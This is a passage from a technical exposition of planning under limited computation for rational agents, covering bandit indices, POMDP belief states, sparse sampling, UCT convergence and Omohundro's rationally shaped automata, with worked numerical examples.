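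The method assumes that each lever's chance of winning stays fixed. In the earlier example, where the machine wins on every third turn, the agent counts three wins and six losses after nine turns and gives every later pull a 4/11 chance of winning until new results change the counts. The designer can catch this problem by checking whether the order of results matters, for instance by comparing early pulls with late ones or pulls after a win with pulls after a loss.

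Adding levers also makes the counts much less useful. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of possible combinations of counts as $O(h^{2n})$ for $n$ levers and $h$ pulls. With ten levers, there are about 69 billion combinations after 20 pulls.

### Gittins indices

In some problems with many levers, the agent can score each lever without considering the others, then pull the one with the highest score. This score, called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payoff that would make the agent indifferent between using the lever and giving it up for that payoff.

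*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates the idea with closed boxes. The agent has an open box worth 10 and can keep the contents of only one box. Opening a closed box costs 1. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each box is otherwise empty.

The agent can open both boxes, and it should start with box 2. Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, is worth 11.4, while the reverse order is worth 11.3. If the agent could open only one more box, it should open box 1, which would gain it $0.5\times 4-1=1$ on average, compared with $0.2\times 8-1=0.6$ for box 2.

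The indices give the right order without comparing these plans. Box 1 has the index $g$ for which the expected gain over $g$ just covers the cost of opening it:

$$\tfrac12(14-g)=1,\quad\text{so } g=12$$

For box 2, $\tfrac15(18-g)=1$, so $g=13$. Both are above 10, and the agent should start with box 2.

For levers, the standard version has an infinite horizon and a discount factor, written $d$ here. The sure alternative is a lever that pays a known amount $p$ at every step. Take the earlier lever R, which always pays 1 or never pays, with equal probability. If the agent tries R and it fails, the agent takes $p$ from then on. It is indifferent when

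$$\frac{p}{1-d}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-d}+\frac12\cdot\frac{d\,p}{1-d}$$

which gives $p=1/(2-d)$. At $d=0.9$, the index is 0.91. The agent should try R before any lever with a known average payoff of less than 0.91, even though R has an expected payoff of only 0.5 on its first pull.

For levers with unknown chances of winning, a computer can find the index by working backwards over the counts for one lever, repeating the calculation for different values of $p$. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) reports that, with three treatments and a cut-off at 100 patients, backward induction over all the counts takes about 1.1 billion evaluations, while the calculation for one treatment takes 4,851 for each value of $p$. The same table of indices works for any number of treatments that share the same form of prior.

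At $d=0.99$, an untried treatment has an index of 0.87. A treatment with one success and two failures has an index of 0.673, slightly above the 0.650 for a treatment with five successes and five failures. The treatment with only three trials has a lower success rate, but its index is higher because the agent has more to learn about it.

The agent can treat the levers separately because waiting doesn't change them. If it leaves a lever alone for ten steps, that lever will offer the same prospects when it returns. This requires several conditions:

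- The agent pulls one lever at a time.
- A lever doesn't change unless the agent pulls it.
- The results of one lever provide no information about another.
- Rewards add up, either with a constant discount rate over an infinite horizon or, as with the boxes, until one option reaches its end.

Gittins and Jones published the result in 1974. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which someone, asked how he would react if told the problem had been solved, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved. They also call the optimality theorem "rather fragile". It can fail, for example, if the agent may take a box without opening it first.

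Omohundro's agent usually violates the last condition, because its horizon is fixed. Every pull leaves less time to use what the agent learns about the other levers, so their prospects change even when they aren't pulled. On the last pull, for example, an agent that uses the 0.99 table will wrongly choose an untried lever over one with a known 80% chance of winning, although the untried lever has only a 50% chance and the agent has no pulls left in which to use the result.

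One remedy is to calculate a separate index, called the Whittle index, for each amount of time left. Villar and colleagues give an untried treatment an index of 0.86 with 80 patients left, 0.81 with 40, and 0.50 with one. Choosing by this index is often close to optimal but doesn't guarantee the exact action. The infinite-horizon version does suit an agent that doesn't know when its run will end. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that a discount factor $d$ is equivalent to a probability of $1-d$ that the run ends after each step.

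Villar and colleagues simulated trials with 148 patients and two treatments, with success rates of 30% and 50%. Random allocation produced an average of 59 successes, the Gittins rule 70 and the Whittle rule 71. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74. But trials under the Gittins rule detected the difference between the treatments only 36% of the time, compared with 81% under random allocation, because the rule gives so few patients the weaker treatment. A designer who also wants reliable evidence has to include that goal in $U$, and the index theorem may then no longer apply.

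Of the other conditions, independence is the first to check. If exactly one of two levers is good, a loss on the first makes the second more likely to be good, but the second lever's index doesn't change. A designer can detect such dependence by checking whether pulling one lever ever changes the agent's forecast for another.

### Belief states

When the agent can't see the world state, it can replace its history with a belief state, the current probability of each possible world state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four cells. The goal is in cell 3, and the other three cells look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. A wall at each end stops it from leaving the row.

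If the robot doesn't see the goal after its first move, its probabilities of being in cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. To calculate the second set, the robot needs only the first set, its latest action and what it saw.

The belief state determines the probabilities of everything that can happen next, so histories that lead to the same belief state can be merged if utility is a sum of rewards. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) shows that Bellman's argument applies unchanged when the belief state replaces the world state. The history has to include any rewards the agent observes, because they can also be evidence about the hidden state.

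Exact computation is difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, but in some problems the agent can reach only a few of them. In the tiger game, where each report is right 85% of the time, the agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. Ten reports can form 1,024 different sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs. With $B$ reachable beliefs at each step, backward induction takes about $N B A S$ operations, because each action leads from one belief to at most $S$ others.

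Subramanian and colleagues give a similar example in machine maintenance. The owner can't see how worn the machine is without stopping to inspect it. The belief depends only on the machine's condition at the last inspection or repair and the time since then. With five possible conditions and a horizon of 100, there are at most about 500 combinations.

There is another way to handle beliefs exactly, even if the agent can reach a great many. Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one decision left, the agent's options are worth:

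- Open the left door: $10-110b$.
- Open the right door: $110b-100$.
- Listen: $-1$.

Plotted against $b$, each option's expected reward is a straight line, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. The agent should open the left door if $b$ is below 0.1, open the right door if it is above 0.9, and otherwise listen, so three lines are enough to give the value of every possible belief. Longer plans also give straight lines, because a plan's expected reward is an average over world states, weighted by the belief. With more than two world states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

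With two decisions left there are $3\times 3^2=27$ plans. Kaelbling and colleagues show that only five are ever best, and all five begin by listening. A program planning three decisions ahead can discard the other 22 because, for any belief, one of the five is at least as good. It then builds on the five and considers $3\times 5^2=75$ plans instead of 2,187.

A plan can be useless even if no single alternative is always better. Suppose one plan is worth 10 in the first world state and 0 in the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 4 in both. At $b=0.5$ the first two are each worth 5, and at every other value of $b$ one of them is worth more than 5, so the program can drop the third. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find plans that can be dropped this way.

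Even so, listing the candidates can be slow. With three actions, ten sensations and five useful plans, there are $3\times 5^{10}$ candidates, or about 29 million, even if only a handful are useful. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids listing them all. It searches for a belief at which changing one part of a known plan would improve that plan, adds the best plan for that belief, and stops when no such belief exists.

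The number of useful plans can grow exponentially with the horizon, and no algorithm can reduce it if the problem requires that many. Exact planning for general POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. The assumption that only a few beliefs or plans matter is therefore the one that fails most often. A designer can check it by counting the plans that remain after each stage. If the count keeps multiplying, the program will run out of time or memory long before it finishes working backward to the first step.

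Less reliable observations can also make the solution larger. In a version of the tiger game with an infinite horizon and discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two reports. If the reports are right only 65% of the time, the agent has to listen until one side is ahead by five, so it needs more memory.

### Pruning with known bounds

Even if no histories merge, a program can skip parts of the tree if utility has a known upper bound. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the program has already computed that action L is worth 0.7. Action R leads to two equally likely sensations, and the program computes that the first is worth 0.3. Even if the second were worth 1, R would be worth only $0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 1=0.65$, so the program can reject R without evaluating the second.

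In general, suppose the program has evaluated some of the sensations that might follow an action. Let $q$ be the total probability of the others and $U_{\max}$ the highest possible utility. The program can abandon the action once

$$\sum_{\text{evaluated } s}P(s)\,V(s)+q\,U_{\max}\le V_{\text{best}}$$

where $V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the best action so far. The program still returns an exactly optimal action, because it rejects only actions that can't beat the current best.

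A program can apply the same reasoning further down the tree. If the first sensation after R had been worth 0.6, the second would have to be worth more than 0.8 for R to beat L. The program could then abandon the second sensation's branch as soon as it knew that nothing in it could exceed 0.8.

A tighter upper bound on a branch's value allows more pruning, and the designer can sometimes get one by solving an easier problem. In a POMDP, an agent that could also see the world state would do at least as well as the real agent. Backward induction computes that agent's value in each state quickly, and averaging these values over the current belief gives an upper bound for the branch.

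The savings are often modest. Suppose there are two actions, and each leads to 1,000 equally likely sensations. The first action is worth 0.7, and every branch of the second is worth 0.5. With a ceiling of 1, the program must evaluate 600 branches of the second action before it can reject it, so it evaluates 1,600 branches instead of 2,000. If it skipped the same fifth at each of ten levels, it would still evaluate about a tenth of the original $2{,}000^{10}$ branches.

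Pruning usually fails because the bounds are loose, in which case the program visits almost the whole tree. Trying the most promising action first can help, because a high $V_{\text{best}}$ lets the program reject the others sooner. A ceiling that is too low is more dangerous, because the program finishes quickly and may have discarded the best action. The designer can catch some of these errors by checking whether any run the program does evaluate exceeds the ceiling.

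## Getting a nearly optimal action from limited search

If a problem has no structure that makes the optimal action quick to compute, a designer can accept a nearly optimal one. An action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best if its expected utility is at most $\varepsilon$ lower, assuming rational choices afterwards. This tolerance lets a program ignore distant rewards, estimate averages from samples, and treat similar histories as the same. Some problems are hard even to approximate, so each shortcut works only under certain conditions.

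### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits only the loss of expected utility. The chosen action may be very different from the best one, and it may be riskier. Suppose $U$ runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and some action makes the best outcome certain. An action with expected utility within 0.01 of that action's could carry a 1% chance of the worst outcome. A designer who can't accept this risk has to choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ or give the worst outcome a much lower utility.

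Small losses also add up. An agent that gives up $\varepsilon$ at each of $N$ steps can lose $N\varepsilon$ in total. If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

### Cutting the search short

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The rewards after the first $H$ steps are then worth at most

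$$\gamma^H R_{\max}+\gamma^{H+1}R_{\max}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This is no more than $\varepsilon$ once

$$H\ge\frac{\ln\big(R_{\max}/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about 7 steps, but raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the depth to 688.

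Ignoring the later rewards lowers each action's calculated value by between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so the action that looks best is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. But the agent ignores later rewards again at every step, so to keep its total loss below 0.1, it should lose no more than 0.01 at each step. This requires a search depth of 66.

Omohundro's agent might not discount future rewards. A reward at step $N$ can then matter as much as one at the next step, so stopping the search before step $N$ is not automatically safe. The designer needs an evaluation function, a rule that estimates what the agent can still gain after the point where the search stops.

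If the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$, the resulting error in the first action's value is at most $\gamma^H e$. The errors for two actions can have opposite signs, so the agent loses at most $2\gamma^H e$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.5$, a depth of 22 keeps the loss below 0.1. This is half the depth the agent needed without an estimate, and the number of runs falls to its square root. Without discounting, the estimate's error affects the first action's value at full size, so a deeper search helps only if the estimate is more accurate later in the run.

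Counting pieces is a poor reward for a chess program, as Hutter noted, but it can work well as an evaluation function because the search corrects some of its mistakes. It does badly if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after the program's queen takes a pawn, the program counts the pawn as a gain, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The usual remedy is to search further in positions where a capture is pending.

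### Sampling the world's responses

A shallow search can still be too wide. If the sensations are images, even a single step has far too many possible results to check. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, avoid going through them all by using a simulator. Given a world state and an action, the simulator returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. Their algorithm draws $C$ next states for each action and applies itself to each of them, down to depth $H$:

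```
function value(state, h):
    if h = 0: return 0
    return the largest score(state, a, h) over all actions a

function score(state, a, h):
    draw C next states from the simulator for (state, a)
    return reward(state, a)
           + γ * the average of value(next, h-1) over those states
```

The agent takes the action with the highest `score(state, a, H)`, and starts again at the next step.

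An opinion poll works for the same reason. Its accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on how many live in the country. The agent learns very little about the probability of each next state from a small sample, but it needs only the average value of those states.

The proof has to deal with two errors at each level. The average of $C$ true values may be off by some amount $\lambda$, and the program has only estimates of those values. If the estimates one level down are wrong by at most $\alpha_h$, the error at the next level up is at most

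$$\alpha_{h+1}=\gamma(\lambda+\alpha_h)$$

Discounting shrinks the errors carried up from the level below, so the error at the top is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)+\gamma^H V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total reward. The chance that any one average is off by more than $\lambda$ falls exponentially with $C$. The tree contains roughly $(kC)^H$ averages, where $k$ is the number of actions. $C$ must be large enough that all of these averages are probably accurate.

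The theorem states that an agent using this algorithm has an expected total reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from every state. The time for each action is $O((kC)^H)$, with

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4},\qquad H=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}}\right\rceil$$

$$C=\frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)$$

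The number of world states doesn't appear, so the theorem holds even if there are infinitely many.

With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, $\lambda=0.0025$, $H=79$ and $C$ is about 55 billion. The bound is then $(1.1\times10^{11})^{79}$, or about $10^{872}$ steps. For comparison, Lloyd estimates around $10^{120}$ operations for the visible universe since the Big Bang. If each action had only ten possible next states, the full tree to the same depth would have about $10^{103}$ branches. With these settings, sampling takes fewer steps than searching the full tree only when an action can lead to more than about 55 billion different states.

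So the theorem removes the dependence on the number of states but still doesn't give a usable program. In practice, a designer picks much smaller values of $C$ and $H$ and gives up the guarantee. With $C=10$ and $H=4$, two actions need only about 160,000 samples at the deepest level.

Kearns and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the running time. States far from the root matter less, so the program can draw only $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples at depth $i$. They estimate that this reduces the running time to its square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. The example would still take about $10^{590}$ steps. Merging copies of the same state helps much more when few states are reachable.

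### A prize at the end of one branch

Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner that relies only on a simulator must do work that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their proof uses a tree in which each of two actions leads to a different new state. One randomly chosen leaf holds a reward of 1, and every other reward is zero. As with the lock, finding one leaf empty gives no information about which of the others holds the reward.

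With $\gamma=0.9$, a prize 21 steps away is worth 0.109 at the start, so an agent that never finds it loses more than 0.1. The tree has $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ leaves at that depth. In general, the number of simulator calls must grow in proportion to $2^H$, where $H$ is now the depth at which the prize is worth about $\varepsilon$.

Taking $10^{872}$ steps may not be necessary. For a fixed discount factor, the lower bound grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while the algorithm's running time grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which exceeds any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The 2002 paper leaves this gap open.

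A planner can do much better if it has more than a simulator or if the world is more regular. If it can list the world states, it can reuse what it learns about each one. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (Sidford, Wang and Wu, 2018) gives a method whose running time is proportional to $XA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon$ just under 1, that expression is about 2 million.

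*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) extends reuse to continuous worlds, where no program can list the states. Its planner draws one shared set of states for each future step instead of separate samples for every action. To evaluate an action, it gives more weight to the states that the action makes more likely. With 50 steps, 1,000 states per step and 10 actions, it makes about 500 million comparisons, a count that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

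The proven error bounds depend only polynomially on the horizon, provided that the shared states cover the places where the actions lead and values vary smoothly enough. The tree with one prize doesn't meet these conditions because its branches never share a state.

### Searching the promising branches first

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on good ones. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees", instead concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced it in 2006, and the Monte Carlo version of AIXI uses a search of this kind. The program runs many simulations from the current state. At each node it takes the action with the highest score

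$$\text{average result so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{m_a}}$$

where $m$ is the number of visits to the node and $m_a$ the number of times the program has tried action $a$ there. When the simulation reaches a new node, the program estimates its value, for example by playing on at random, and updates the averages along the path.

Suppose the program has visited a node 100 times. It has tried L 80 times with an average of 0.6, and R 20 times with an average of 0.5. L scores $0.6+0.34=0.94$ and R scores $0.5+0.68=1.18$, so the program tries R next. Each try of R shrinks its bonus, so the program returns to L if R keeps doing badly.

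AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a different bonus. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), its score also includes a neural network's initial rating of each action. The search never entirely stops trying inferior actions. In a test with two slot machines, the worse machine's share of the simulations fell only as one over the square root of the total number of simulations.

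Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the original proof that UCT finds the best action was incomplete. UCT's bonus comes from a theory of slot machines with independent payoffs, but in a tree, the result of an action depends on what the program chooses further down, and those choices change as it learns. Shah, Xie and Xu replaced the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to $m^{1/4}/\sqrt{m_a}$ and proved that the corrected version converges. Its error after $n$ simulations is a fraction of the evaluation function's error plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to worlds with random transitions in 2025.

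Convergence can still take an extremely long time. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed this in 2007 with a chain of 25 decisions. Stopping at once earns a reward of 0.96, stopping one step later earns 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Going all the way gives a reward of 1. Every early result makes continuing look like a mistake, so the program keeps choosing to stop at once.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) correct an oversight in the original proofs and show that a version of UCT with a polynomial bonus needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations to find the reward of 1. A breadth-first search, which examines every branch level by level, needs about 34 million steps. AlphaZero's rule does similarly badly if its network rates both actions equally. For the original UCT, the lower bound is a tower of exponentials whose height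 grows with the depth of the chain. A program can avoid these bounds by never revisiting a finished branch, but the same problem returns if the branches never end.

*Agent-UCT* (July 2026) proves a guarantee with the same weakness for a variant of UCT. The proof gives explicit constants and has been checked by computer in the language Lean. With two actions, no penalties and the bonus above, a node may need 1.6 billion visits before the theorem guarantees that each action has been tried more than ten times. The node above it may need exponentially more visits again, so the requirement grows as a tower of exponentials with the depth of the tree.

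A simple precaution is to use half the computing time for breadth-first search. The program then finds the prize in the chain after at most about 67 million steps. This only helps if breadth-first search is feasible.

*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026) describes TrailBlazer, a more cautious adaptive planner from 2016. It drops an action only when the upper bound on that action's value falls below the lower bound on another's. The number of samples it needs depends on how many branches are nearly optimal. With two actions, two possible next states and $\gamma=0.9$, that number grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^{6.6}$ if one action is clearly best almost everywhere, and as $(1/\varepsilon)^{13.2}$ if the two are always close. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, these are 4 million and 14 trillion samples.

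*Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) tested another adaptive planner and found a similar advantage. On random problems with five actions and $\gamma=0.7$, the planner used about a tenth as many simulator calls as sparse sampling.

### When sensations reveal enough

These planners assume that the agent sees the world state. In a POMDP it has only its history, but it may not need much of that history if recent sensations reveal enough about the current state.

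Suppose two agents listen for the tiger, and each report is right 85% of the time. One starts 50% sure that the tiger is on the left, and the other 10% sure. After both hear "left" four more times than "right", they are 99.9% and 99.1% sure. Their starting beliefs now hardly matter, so an agent that had forgotten everything before those reports would do almost as well.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, turn this into a general condition. Let $b$ and $b'$ be any two beliefs about the state, and let $Ob$ and $Ob'$ be the probabilities they imply for the next sensation. The problem is $\omega$-observable if

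$$\lVert Ob-Ob'\rVert_1\ge\omega\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Listening for the tiger has $\omega=0.7$. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\omega=0.5$. The condition places no restriction on how the world changes.

They prove that an agent that starts from a uniform belief and uses only the last $t$ steps has, on average, a belief within $(1-\omega^4)^tX$ of the correct one. The program can therefore do backward induction over short windows of history instead of whole histories. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

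$$N\,(SA)^{c\log(XN/\varepsilon)/\omega^4}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The horizon has moved from the exponent into a logarithm in the exponent. Computer scientists call such running times quasipolynomial. They grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. At $K=1{,}000$, for example, $K^{\log_2K}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^K$ is about $10^{301}$.

The window needed to guarantee a small error can still be long. With ten states and the sensor that is random half the time, the bound on the belief error falls below 0.01 only after 108 steps. With ten sensations and two actions, there are about $10^{140}$ possible windows of that length.

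### Decodability

Observability fails completely if two states look the same. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, the robot recognises the goal but can't tell the other three cells apart, so $\omega=0$. In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues published a weaker condition that covers this case. A problem is $\rho$-decodable if there is a rule $D$ for guessing the state from a single sensation that is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state $x$ is:

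$$\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,D(x\mid s)\ge\rho\qquad\text{for every }x$$

In the corridor, the robot can recognize the goal when it sees it and otherwise guess one of the three identical cells at random, so $\rho=1/3$. Every problem with $X$ states is at least $1/X$-decodable, because the agent can guess a state uniformly at random. The condition is therefore useful only if $\rho$ stays well above $1/X$.

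If the agent made such a guess at every step, then over about $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one guess would be right with probability $1-\delta$. If it knew which guess was right, it could start from that state, update on everything since, and forget everything earlier. It doesn't know, so for each recent step it keeps the probability that the last correct guess occurred then. These probabilities and the recent history determine its belief almost exactly.

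The window alone may not be enough. Suppose the agent is in one of two buildings with identical floor plans and can never leave. Its sensations identify the room but give only a faint hint about the building. Ten steps provide almost no evidence about the building, while thousands could settle the question. The stored probabilities preserve this old evidence, because a guess that names the first building is more likely to be right if earlier hints favored that building. Dobson and colleagues use a similar example to show that the influence of an agent's initial beliefs can take a number of steps proportional to $X$ to fade, even when $\rho$ is constant.

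Their program rounds the stored probabilities to a grid and works backwards over windows and grid points. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in a time that is polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{c_1\,A\,S\,X\,N}{\varepsilon}\right)^{c_2\log(c_3N/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. For the corridor with a horizon of 1,000 and $\varepsilon=1$, their settings give a window of 92 steps. That allows up to about $10^{111}$ windows, compared with $10^{602}$ full histories.

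A designer can compute the best $\rho$ in polynomial time with linear programming, but computing $\omega$ exactly is NP-hard. Every $\omega$-observable problem is at least $\omega^2/9$-decodable.

Golowich and colleagues also derived a matching lower bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that hypothesis has been refuted, so their proof no longer rules out a faster planner. Let $K$ be the largest of the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and sensations. If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm would run in time $K^{o(\log K)}$, even with constant $\omega$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the exponent couldn't grow more slowly than $\log K$. The same would hold for decodable problems. The proof's translation of 3-SAT formulas into planning problems is still valid, so a much faster planner would give a faster method for 3-SAT.

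### Choosing a method

The first things to check are whether the agent can see the world state, how many states there are, and how far ahead rewards matter.

| Situation | Method to try | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state, few enough states to list | Backward induction, with sampled probabilities if necessary | The state leaves out something relevant |
| Visible state, many possible next states, short horizon | Sparse sampling | A large reward just beyond the cut |
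| Visible state, longer horizon, early results that predict later ones | UCT or a similar adaptive search | Early results that mislead |
| Visible state, actions that lead to overlapping sets of states | Shared samples for each step | A few samples carry almost all the weight |
| Hidden state, very few states | Backward induction over a grid of beliefs | The grid becomes too large |
| Hidden state, informative sensations | A short window of history | Faint evidence that builds up slowly |

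*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sparse sampling as practical only for short horizons or moderate discounting. A grid of beliefs is limited by the number of states rather than the horizon. At a resolution of 1%, the grid needs about 177,000 points for four states and about $5\times10^{21}$ for 20 states.

If the state is hidden and none of these methods is feasible, the designer can compare a limited set of strategies, such as rules that use only the latest sensation. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng use a simulator to generate random trees that contain a result for every sequence of actions. Each tree can score every strategy, so the number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. For 99% confidence, going from a thousand strategies to a million requires about 60%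 more trees. The size of a complete tree is exponential in the horizon, but the program can build only the branches visited by the strategies it tries. The chosen strategy is nearly as good as the best one in the set, which may be much worse than the best overall.

### Spotting a poor approximation

A quick way to test whether $C$ is large enough is to repeat the search with different random samples. If the chosen action keeps changing and the estimated values differ widely between runs, $C$ is too small. If only the action changes and the values are stable, the actions are probably almost equally good. Similarly, searching a few steps deeper tests whether the search stops too early. Neither test is conclusive, because the program can repeatedly miss the same large reward many steps away.

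The agent's predictions can also be too optimistic. Suppose ten actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the program samples each action ten times. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.74, although every action's true value is 0.5. Taking the maximum at every level of a tree can compound this error. The designer should therefore compare the predicted value with the average reward over many new simulations.

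To test whether early results mislead the search, the designer can hide a large reward behind several unpromising steps in a small version of the problem. An exact calculation shows whether the agent should pursue the reward. If the search misses it, the search will probably miss similar rewards in the full problem.

Sometimes a designer can bound the loss without knowing the best policy. Simulating the agent's policy many times gives an estimate of its expected utility, and an upper bound of the kind used for pruning limits the expected utility of any policy. If the agent averages 8.1 and the upper bound is 8.6, it loses at most about 0.5, apart from sampling error. If the upper bound is 20, the approximation may be poor or the bound may be loose, and the designer needs a tighter bound to tell which.

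## Designing the best agent for a limited computer

If a computer is too limited to work out the rational action, its designer can instead look for the program with the highest expected utility among all those the computer can run. That program may never calculate an expected utility itself. For example, on a slow enough computer, the best program for a missile battery might fire at every rocket.

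Omohundro calls such a program a rationally shaped system. A fully rational "shaper" picks it from a class $C$ of limited machines. In practice, the shaper might be a team of engineers or a process such as evolution, which shapes animals to survive and reproduce.

### Choosing an automaton

Each machine in the class is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal conditions, or memory states. When the sensation $S_t$ arrives, a transition rule $T$ moves the automaton from memory state $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$. An action rule $f$ then gives the action for that memory state:

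$$x_t=T(S_t,x_{t-1}),\qquad A_t=f(x_t)$$

The shaper chooses both rules to maximise expected utility:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{(f,T)\in C}\;\sum_{S_{1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N))$$

In Omohundro's own version the subscripts are shifted by one, so that the automaton reacts to every sensation one step late.

$U$ and $P$ belong to the shaper. The automaton needs only the two rules, which can be small tables. Take the earlier problem in which lever L pays 1 with probability 0.6 and lever R either always pays 1 or never pays, with equal probability, but allow three pulls:

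| Automaton | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always pull L | 1.8 |
| Pull R first and after any win, and L after any loss | 1.92 |
| Pull R until it fails, then pull L for good | 2.1 |

The automaton in the middle row reacts only to the latest payoff. If R fails and L then pays, it goes back to R, which will never pay. The automaton in the last row avoids this by remembering that R has failed. It has two memory states and does no arithmetic, yet it earns as much on average as the fully rational agent.

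### How many automata there are

With $M$ memory states, the transition rule has $MS$ entries with $M$ possible values each, and the action rule has $M$ entries with $A$ possible values each. The number of automata is therefore

$$M^{MS}A^M$$

With two memory states, two sensations and two actions, there are $2^4\times2^2=64$ automata. A designer could check them all by hand, and 42 of them only ever take one action. With ten of each, there are $10^{100}\times10^{10}=10^{110}$ automata. Some differ only in how their memory states are numbered, but removing these duplicates divides the total by at most about 360,000.

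The shaper must go through $10^{10}$ sequences of sensations to score one automaton over ten steps directly from the formula. Scoring every automaton this way would take about $10^{120}$ computational steps, which is Lloyd's estimate of how many the visible universe could have performed so far. Expectimax takes between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ computational steps for the same horizon, sensations and actions. Searching every automaton for the best limited agent takes vastly more computation than running the unlimited one.

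Designing a limited agent can still make sense, because the shaper only has to search once and can then run the result on millions of cheap devices. The shaper also doesn't have to check every automaton, since evolution and machine training both improve a system through many small changes. Omohundro notes that an effective shaper can be simpler than the system it shapes. But these methods aren't guaranteed to find the best machine in the class, so the fully rational shaper is itself an idealisation.

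### From constant action to full rationality

Omohundro argues that the best design passes through a natural series of architectures as computing resources grow. With almost no resources, the system takes the same action every time, which can even be fully rational. For example, an agent on a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right end should always move left.

With slightly more resources, the system can respond to its latest sensation. Omohundro's example is an agent on a grid with a reward at the centre and punishment around the edge. The agent senses only whether each of its two coordinates is negative, zero or positive, so it has nine possible sensations. A nine-entry table is enough to steer it to the centre.

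The next stage is simple learning, in which an agent with two levers of unknown quality tries both for a while, then settles on the one that seems better. After that the system begins to deliberate, building models of its world and reasoning about them. Omohundro imagines an agent that might be in any of several complicated environments and doesn't have enough memory to store the best policy for each. It starts with a compact description of every environment, finds out which one it is in, and deletes the other descriptions. It then uses the freed memory to work out a detailed policy, spending computing time only on the environment it is in.

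As resources increase further, the system can model and improve parts of its own reasoning, then redesign itself completely, and finally compute the fully rational action.

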